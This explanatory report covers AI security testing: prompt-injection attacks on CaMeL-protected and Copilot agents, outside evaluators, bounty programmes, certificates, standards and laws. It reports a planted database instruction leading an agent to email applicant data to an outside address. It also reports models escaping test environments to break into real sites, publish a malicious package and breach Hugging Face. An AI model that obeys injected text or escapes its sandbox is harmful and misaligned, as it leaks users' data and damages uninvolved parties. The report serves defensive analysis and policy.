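SearchLeak exposes a different gap in CaMeL, which treats the user's request as trusted. In SearchLeak, the instructions were inside a link and arrived as the user's request. The "Summarize with AI" buttons work the same way. Builders can close this gap fairly easily by requiring the user to read and confirm any request from a link before it runs.

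Attackers can also still tamper with the content of a legitimate action. A hostile message can make the summary to the manager false or empty. If the assistant is replying to the attacker, the second model may hide confidential text in the reply, and only a policy about who may read which data can prevent this.

The protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

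The proposed fix gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and has the interpreter refuse any instruction that contains text from a tool. With this change, no attack in the tests succeeded, but performance on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. All of these tests ran with CaMeL's security policies switched off, so they do not measure how much usefulness a company would lose under strict policies.

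### Secure the system or the model?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can give reliable guarantees, but they think a well-designed system may still be secure when its model is not. David C's advice to builders rests on the same view, and the attacks so far support it. In both Copilot attacks, a change to ordinary code would have prevented the data leak, while the injection detector Microsoft relied on in EchoLeak failed to catch a politely worded email.

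Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find the month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In the secure design, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then no longer make the agent send other documents to a stranger. At worst, it can still be mistaken for an invoice, which they consider tolerable because an attacker could achieve the same by submitting a real one.

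Isolating the model does not protect a fraud detector from that remaining error. The bank relies on the model to classify payments correctly, and an attacker who gets a fraudulent payment approved does not need access to tools, links or private data.

The bank can still limit its losses somewhat through system design. It can cap the size of a payment, delay the first payment to a new recipient, and have staff check a random sample of approved payments. It can also use information that is hard for the fraudster to alter, such as the age of the account. These measures limit the loss from each mistake, but they don't reduce the number of mistakes. If payments above $500 need a manual check, a fraudster who has found a reliable way past the model can still take $1 million in 2,000 payments unless someone notices the pattern.

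ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, a summary of IBM's 2025 report, reports that attacks that make a model misjudge its input are rare but potentially very damaging. They may be more common than they appear, because an approved fraudulent payment looks like any other payment until the victim complains, and the bank may then record it as ordinary fraud.

The builder of the email assistant should therefore spend first on permissions, links and approval, which are cheaper to fix than the model and can be tested conclusively. A bank buying a fraud detector should spend much more of its budget on having people attack the model. The assistant's builder still has to test the model too, because permission settings won't catch a summary that gives the wrong account number for an invoice.

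## Who outside the company tests, and how independent are they?

A builder that wants outsiders to attack its product can usually hire a testing firm or offer rewards to people who find flaws. The outside testers most often in the news are non-profit evaluators such as METR and the government institutes in London and Washington. They mostly examine the models of a few leading developers and are unlikely to test the email assistant or a bank's fraud detector.

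Most outside testers depend on the company under test for something, whether money, access or permission to publish:

| Tester | Who pays | Usual access | What they may publish | What they mostly test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired firms | The company under test | Whatever the contract allows | Usually nothing without the client's consent | The client's product |
| Bounty hunters | The company, for reports it accepts | The product on sale | Usually the flaw, after the company fixes it | Products on sale |
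| University labs | Grants, universities and company gifts | Mostly public products and open-weight models | Their own findings | Whatever they choose to study |
| Non-profit evaluators | Donors, and sometimes developers | Unreleased models and some internal records | Reports that the developer has reviewed | Leading developers' models |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Unreleased models, by agreement | Selected findings | Leading developers' models |

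### Testing firms for hire

A penetration test contract lists the targets, the systems to leave alone and the conditions for stopping. The client pays for the test, receives the report and normally decides who else may read it, so the client's customers may get only a short summary when they ask for evidence.

The client's reason for buying a test affects how thorough it is. A bank worried about fraud loses money if the testers miss something, but a start-up that needs a clean report to close a sale has less reason to want a long list of flaws, and a testing firm that hopes to be hired again knows this. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the same concern about AI auditors in an interview with CNBC (2026), asking whether auditors who publish an unfavourable report will stop getting work.

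Some firms specialise in testing AI. Vals AI builds benchmarks that measure how well models do the work of particular industries. It has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC, and announced $40 million of new funding in August. Its benchmarks can help a buyer choose a capable model, but not necessarily one that resists attack. Irregular, which also specialises in AI, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. In 2026 its work caused damage of the kind that testing is meant to prevent.

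### How Irregular's tests reached real companies

Testers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it fictional targets on an isolated network. In one of Irregular's tests, an OpenAI model was told it had no internet access, but the network was connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real site.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. A commentary in SC Media reports that the company found three cases of models reaching real systems from test environments run by outside firms. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. In one case, the model solved its exercise by publishing a malicious software package in a public registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it.

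Irregular later traced its customers' incidents to the same underlying problem in one test scenario, fixed it, and notified the affected parties. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Meta was also affected. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents of this kind, so the problem was not confined to one testing firm. It added that some cyber tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. A gap in the test's isolation is therefore more dangerous than it would be with the public version of the model.

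Several developers had bought tests from the same specialist, so one faulty scenario affected all of them. Tests from a single outside firm are independent of the developers but can share the same flaws. But testing in-house would not have avoided the risk. In the most serious incident of the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

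### What bounty programmes pay for

Bounty hunters attack the product that customers use, usually without its source code or parameters. They have a strong incentive to find flaws because the company pays them only for reports it accepts. But the company decides what counts as a flaw, and its programmes provide little evidence of how hard anyone looked, so a year without reports could mean that the product is robust or that few people tried to break it.

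OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for a severe problem that researchers can reproduce consistently, according to SecurityWeek. It covers agents such as Atlas, the coding tool Codex, and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. Ways around OpenAI's protections against abuse also qualify if they could lead to material harm. OpenAI sets each reward at its discretion. If a researcher expects one idea in five to qualify, each idea is worth at most $1,500 on average, which is not much for several days of skilled work.

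Microsoft's severity table leaves out attacks that only change the model's text, which excludes most jailbreaks. In November 2024, Microsoft (2024) doubled its awards for AI flaws. Its Zero Day Quest contest paid out $1.6 million in its first edition. For the second, Microsoft offered up to $5 million in total for flaws in its cloud and AI products, including Copilot, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities* (2025). Microsoft encourages participants to publish their findings after it fixes the flaws.

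Google opened a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025. The rules at launch excluded jailbreaks but covered attacks that make a product act against its user, such as a hidden instruction that unlocks someone's door. The largest award was $20,000 before bonuses. By contrast, in May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden requests, against safeguards it had not yet released. Companies revise their rules often, so these terms may have changed.

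Because of these differences, a discovery that one company values may be worth nothing to another. Microsoft could rate the forwarding email Critical, but with three successes in ten attempts, it would fall below OpenAI's threshold. A researcher who wants to be paid therefore has a reason to stop looking for attacks like this one.

A report to one company may also never reach others whose systems have the same weakness. OpenAI (2025) assigns public CVE identifiers to technical security flaws that outsiders find in its products, but flaws in a model's behaviour rarely get one. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. Researchers would use a standard form for reporting AI flaws and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would accept a wide range of reports and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure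 would then pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

The third remedy would help the 50 builders who rent the same model, because the other 49 could learn from a report about one builder's product. But a jailbreak that works on many models becomes more likely to leak with each company that receives it, and some of those companies could do little until their supplier retrained the model.

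### Universities

University researchers are more independent than a hired firm because they choose what to study and publish their own findings. However, they usually lack money and access to unreleased systems.

In July 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on how the labs use the money. Some labs study how attackers could manipulate AI systems, and others how AI could help defenders. The University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026) and NYU (NYU, 2026) each received $25,000. If every gift was that size, the total was $450,000, less than a third of what Microsoft paid in the first Zero Day Quest.

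Gifts without conditions protect a lab's freedom to reach conclusions Microsoft may not like. But the lab does not have to test Microsoft products, so the gifts support research without providing assurance about Copilot. The second part of EXTRA is closer to testing, because Microsoft is recruiting specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack for red-team exercises. This could reduce the field's reliance on tests in English.

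### Non-profit evaluators

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies the risk that people will lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research looks mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Both focus more on what a model might do by itself than on what an attacker could make it do. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 2026 assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark, which contributed to the developers' system cards.

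Developers decide how much these evaluators see. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms as of November 2025. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of models and, where it thought this necessary, versions with fewer safeguards. Some could also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, regardless of their results, though some declined.

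The testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. OpenAI said it checked for confidential information and factual accuracy. Excerpts from the contracts define confidential information broadly, including the output of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the terms of the contract. A tester who thought the access was inadequate might therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to explain why.

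In survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside evaluators could publish freely if they tested the released model, but needed approval to publish results from before release. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its system cards, so the outside results in a system card from that time are best read as the developer's selection.

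Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Staff may use a model inside the company long before customers do. The risk then depends partly on who monitors the model and how the company responds to warnings, which an evaluator with only the finished model cannot examine.

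The investigation of the Hugging Face incident gave outsiders much more access. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, examine internal records. METR took no payment for this work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the team first had two days on site, later extended to six. The team's findings were valuable, but the three researchers had too much material to check themselves in that time. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, and they warned that the agents had much worse judgement than people.

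### The government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, are publicly funded, so they do not need developers' fees, but they still need developers' cooperation. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let both bodies test their leading models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The tests focus on national security and large-scale threats to public safety, including AI-driven cyberattacks.

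The companies also help the institutes develop their methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with NIST on ways to provoke unexpected behaviour and misuse. Microsoft compares this work to safety tests on cars. The arrangement is sensible because developers know things about their systems that an institute would take months to discover, but it also gives developers some influence over the tests they will face.

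A customer of the email assistant benefits indirectly if its supplier's model has been through these tests, but the institutes have no reason to examine the assistant itself.

### Promises of closer access

Pressure for more outside testing grew in September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and public warnings from departing researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one of the principles would give a company time to fix problems before the assessors published them.

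On 29 September, President Trump presented a one-page accord to technology executives at the White House. It encouraged each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called it "morally binding", but the accord is voluntary. According to CNBC, it was the closest thing the industry had to a set of standards.

Anthropic's first named partner was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Faculty's staff will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for the work directly because it considers the work urgent, but it has said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also in talks with METR and other non-profits that planned to fund their own work.

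### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The researchers and the company give different reasons for the dismissals, in a dispute that concerns contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and he pointed out that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that he was accused of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied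 ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company repeatedly denied their allegations and said it agreed with the recommendations in their open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* relays the company's further claim that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

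The public statements do not show who is right. A company that lets evaluators see unreleased models has good reason to control what other information leaves the company, and employees can break such rules with good intentions. But outside testing can suffer whoever is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and an evaluator learns much less from staff who think a conversation could get them fired.

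Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but six weeks later OpenAI chose METR as one of four organisations to work inside the company.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI named the four on 16 November, in the same week that California's attorney general sued it over what he called a "loss of control". The announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, started a pilot with a different task for each assessor:

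| Assessor | Task | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later the monitoring of models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
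| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo's terms are better than those OpenAI offered a year earlier. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo be allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. When information is removed, Apollo may explain how that affects what readers can conclude.

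Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate evidence. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had been switched off for two weeks, a gap in the logs would count as separate evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but might never learn what it was.

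OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Apollo will see relevant code and training data and can query intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods.

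Critics compared these conditions with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None had access to the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff help evaluators "find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

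OpenAI itself says METR's assessment will also be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted outside researchers to have code and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (28 November 2026) considers the four organisations credible and the investigations valuable, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because OpenAI's researchers are its main audience. The post cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but Goodfire's work in the pilot is mostly a service to OpenAI.

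Even with complete access, the four would give the email assistant's customers little direct assurance, because their first assessments cover models during training and internal use, not the products that companies sell.

### Money and people

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026, it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. With donations on this scale, it does not need to charge developers fees. But CNBC reported in October that it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the developers it assesses employ thousands.

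Embedded evaluation needs a lot of people. Apollo's pilot will use six people for four months to examine four claims at one developer. An organisation of 50 could staff eight such teams if nobody did any other work. It would be impossible to extend embedded evaluation to the thousands of companies that build products on these models, so their customers should not expect it.

Cheaper automated testing will help somewhat. According to the SC Media commentary, researchers at the 2026 Black Hat security conference said the cost of red-teaming an agent had fallen to a fraction of what it was, so an ordinary builder can afford to run more test attacks. People still need to check the results, since the Hugging Face investigators found that their AI agents' analysis was often wrong or hard to understand.

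More money does not by itself make evaluators independent. If every developer paid into a common fund but still chose its own evaluator, an evaluator who wrote harsh reports could lose work, so the fund would have to assign evaluators as well as pay them. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, wants governments to license evaluators because those that depend on large developers for revenue may otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing would make it possible to remove careless evaluators, but it would not give evaluators more access unless the law also required that.

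### What a testing contract should record

A builder that hires a testing firm can write a better contract, even though it cannot solve the industry's funding problem. The SC Media commentary begins with a question that the Irregular incidents raised: if the firm discovers that it misconfigured a test environment three months earlier, can it tell a client whether the client's tests ran there?

To answer that, the firm needs a dated record of every run, which includes:

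- the version of the test environment and the network access it actually had
- the list of targets
- the model and the safeguards that were switched on
- whether other clients shared the environment
- where to find the stored evidence.

A statement in the contract that "the environment is isolated" is no substitute for a record, because the record will be needed if that statement turns out to be false. Good records also help investigators. After the July attack, Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents.

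Testing contracts usually require the firm to report an incident that affects the client's own data or test. The commentary recommends two further clauses. The first would require the firm to tell the client about a serious fault in any environment the client's tests used, even if the firm found the fault while working for someone else. The second would give the client the right to ask the firm to check the client's past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. Without that right, a small client may never learn whether its test attacked an uninvolved third party.

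For the email assistant, the contract should also cover publication. The builder should agree on a deadline for fixing the flaws, and its customers should be able to read the testers' own summary, which should mention anything the builder removed. The testers' payment should not depend on the result, and the contract should let them publicly disagree if the builder misquotes them.

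## What do security certificates, standards and laws say about the model?

A customer who asks a builder for evidence of security often gets a certificate instead of a test report. A builder can earn the most common certificates without anyone attacking its model. Some newer technical standards call for builders to test their models but let them decide what counts as a pass. The laws that require audits or robustness mostly apply to a few large developers, or to uses such as hiring that have little to do with an email assistant.

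### Process, controls or product

A certificate can attest to three quite different things:

- The company manages risk by a defined process. For example, the builder has a procedure for working out what could go wrong if the assistant forwards mail, and for deciding what to do about it.
- Stated controls operated over a period. For example, from January to June the builder closed the accounts of departing employees within a day, as it had promised.
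- A product withstood a test. For example, someone sent the assistant hostile emails under stated conditions, and no confidential mail left.

ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international standard for information security, covers a company's process for managing security risks. The company assesses its own risks and chooses controls to address them. It must also compare its choices with a list of 93 controls and explain any it leaves out. A certification body audits this process, and the certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The list includes security testing during development, but the company decides what to test, so a model builder can satisfy that control with penetration tests of its website and servers.

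ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It requires the company to assess how its AI systems could affect people, and to document how it tests them and the criteria it uses. Because the company sets the criteria, it might choose "the assistant summarises 95% of ordinary messages correctly" and meet that without testing the assistant on any hostile emails. A good auditor would ask why the company's risk assessment ignored prompt injection, but the standard does not instruct the auditor to attempt one.

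SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Strictly speaking, it is not a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers how they operated over several months. The auditor usually checks a sample, such as 25 of the year's 300 software changes, to see whether someone approved each one. If the builder lists "our red team attacks every release" as a control, the auditor will look for evidence that the exercises took place, but won't repeat the attacks or judge the red team's skill.

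These three schemes are still useful because they are meant to prevent failures such as the exposed databases, default passwords and misconfigured cloud systems behind many AI breaches. A SOC 2 Type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests and the cases where a control failed, so a customer can learn more from it than from a one-page certificate.

AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, adds a test of the product. It comes from AIUC, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. The standard includes more than 50 safeguards, quarterly third-party tests and a certificate that lasts a year, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind it. The Cloud Security Alliance says the tests attack the agent in production and cover risks including prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls.

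| Scheme | What it mainly attests | Must someone attack the model? | Required level of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A process for managing security risks | No | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A process for managing AI risks | No | None, since the company sets its own criteria |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Controls that operated over a period | No | None |
| AIUC-1 | Controls and a product test | Yes, as part of the agent | No published attack success rate that applies to every agent |

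The Cloud Security Alliance says that in an AIUC-1 certification, AIUC's staff first help the company fix gaps and then run the attacks, after which an independent auditor decides whether the agent conforms. These roles matter to a buyer because AIUC is testing a product it has just helped to improve, and it has an interest in its standard succeeding. The outside auditor reduces this problem but may not remove it. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, by the large certification body BSI, describes BSI's part as an audit of "operational controls", meaning governance, policies and processes. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality standards, includes the scheme because the topic matters, but warns that it is the commercial initiative of a single small company.

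AIUC does not appear to publish a maximum attack success rate for certified agents. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might both earn a certificate, and a customer who saw only the certificates would not know that attacks succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5 in a shared test.

A certifier could publish each agent's attack success rate, along with the number of attempts and the definition of success, without setting a single pass mark. The same mark may not suit every agent, since a 2% rate may be tolerable for an assistant that only drafts text but unacceptable for one that pays invoices. A fixed test with a known pass mark would also encourage builders to train on the test.

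### Lists that describe threats

Builders often cite a well-known list of threats alongside their certificates in sales material. Most of these lists help testers decide what to try and contain no test that a product could pass or fail.

Vassilev and colleagues wrote NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, to give the field a common language and to inform later standards and practice guides. It also covers the limits of existing defences. NIST plans to update it every year, according to a NIST announcement circulated at Auburn University. The taxonomy sets no requirements, but builders can use it to check that their testers have considered data poisoning as well as prompt injection.

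MITRE ATLAS, a public database run by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' techniques by purpose, such as gaining access or stealing data, and gives each technique an identifier. It also includes case studies, such as Skylight Cyber's attack on Cylance's antivirus product. Reports from different testing firms are easier to compare if they use ATLAS identifiers. However, a product described as "aligned with ATLAS" may only have a test report that uses the same vocabulary.

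OWASP publishes several ranked lists, including one for agents. Prompt injection comes first in its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The ranking reflects its contributors' judgement, so the builder of the email assistant can't use it to determine which risk is greatest for that product.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, first released in November 2025, explains how to test the application, model, infrastructure and data layers of an AI system. A customer could reasonably write parts of the guide into a contract, because two people can agree on whether a tester ran a given test. The guide is voluntary, and testers who follow it may still not adapt their attacks to the product's defences.

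### Standards that set requirements

In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), which sets requirements for securing AI. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* notes that the standard treats AI as a separate category of technology with its own risks, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The standard developed from an April 2025 specification, which ETSI (2025) describes as 13 principles divided into 72 trackable ones across five phases of a system's life.

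Both documents build on a British government code of practice. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the code, developers "shall" test their models and systems before release, and companies that operate a system "shall" test it before they deploy it. They "should" use independent testers with relevant skills, but because this is only a recommendation, a builder can comply by testing its own product. The code also treats a major update as a new version that needs new tests, which is sound advice for a builder whose supplier keeps replacing the model. It sets no minimum testing effort and no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

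EN 304 223 is voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to it. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. Following the standard may improve a builder's security, but does not by itself show that the builder complies with the EU's AI Act.

NIST is working on two unfinished documents that would turn its advice into something closer to requirements. Both now appear under old and new titles, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

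One of them is a cybersecurity profile, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. NIST took comments on the draft until January 2026, held three working sessions in April and May, and planned to release a fuller draft for public comment during 2026. The project has since been renamed, and its page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Even the final profile will be voluntary. It will help a company organise its work and set priorities, but will not certify any product.

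The other project is a set of control overlays, each of which adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. US federal agencies have to use that catalogue, so an overlay could become binding in practice for companies that sell to them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents, which would suit the email assistant, and one for predictive models, which would suit a bank's fraud detector. So far NIST has published a concept paper and, for predictive models only, an annotated outline from January 2026. It has not published a draft of the overlay for agents, so builders cannot yet show that they comply with it.

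### What Article 15 asks for

The EU's AI Act contains a legal requirement for robustness. Article 15 says that high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and keep to it throughout their life. Each of the three words has its own rules:

- Accuracy: the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must state the level of accuracy and how it measured it in the instructions for use.
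- Robustness: the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If it keeps learning after its release, the provider must also limit the risk that its own biased outputs will distort what it learns next.
- Cybersecurity: the system must resist outsiders who try to change how it behaves. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

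The EU AI Act uses "robustness" in the broad sense that standards bodies prefer and puts deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, so a system could meet the robustness requirement and still fail the cybersecurity one. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, perhaps because lawmakers settled most of the wording before agents were common, but an email that hijacks a model fits the article's description of an input designed to cause a mistake.

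The Act gives no number for what counts as "appropriate" under Article 15, and a sensible number would depend on the system. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill the gap. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the rules it covers, but only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting separate standards on robustness and cybersecurity for AI. They missed their original deadline, and in October 2025 they were aiming to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026. Until the standards are cited, companies have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" means and be ready to defend the decision.

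The delay is one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even then, many of these services will be outside Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging a person's creditworthiness but expressly excludes detecting financial fraud, so it doesn't cover the bank's fraud filter. Confirming that a traveller matches their passport is probably excluded too. The email assistant isn't on the list either, unless a customer starts using it to rank job applicants. The customer may then legally become the "provider", with all the provider's duties, because it has changed the system's purpose.

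For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance and no outsider has to check the model. But the Act will require the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which the provider tested it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that level. Few certificates give customers a statement like this, which they could hold the provider to.

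Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which they attack their own models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The testing is meant to find "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm, so it may reveal little about whether the model would forward one company's mail.

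### Audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) also requires transparency and incident reports, as California and New York already do. The act takes effect in January 2027, and the annual audits begin in January 2028.

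The rules on auditor independence are stricter than those in most testing contracts. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, though the developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises without taking copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version.

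The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which mostly means checking whether the developer wrote, published and followed a safety framework. The developer chooses the framework's thresholds and the measures it will take when a model crosses them, so an auditor could find that a developer fully followed a weak framework. The law does not require the auditor to attack the model. In these respects the audit resembles a SOC 2 report more than a red-team exercise, although the auditor also needs access to people with technical expertise in the safety of such models.

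The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is also about very large disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision. A stolen email about an acquisition would normally fall far short of this definition.

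Most companies are outside the audit rule. It applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The builder of the email assistant would not need an audit because it rents its model, and a firm that trains a fraud detector would not need one even if many banks relied on it.

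The penalties are modest for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer covered. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, so a customer who lost money could not sue under this law.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins note that financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits. The organisations that come closest to having both, such as METR, are small and already busy.

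### California regulates the auditors

California signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that address this shortage by setting rules for auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must show technical expertise, explain their methods and have ways to manage conflicts of interest. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not require anyone to use such an organisation or undergo an audit, and the state does not endorse any AI system.

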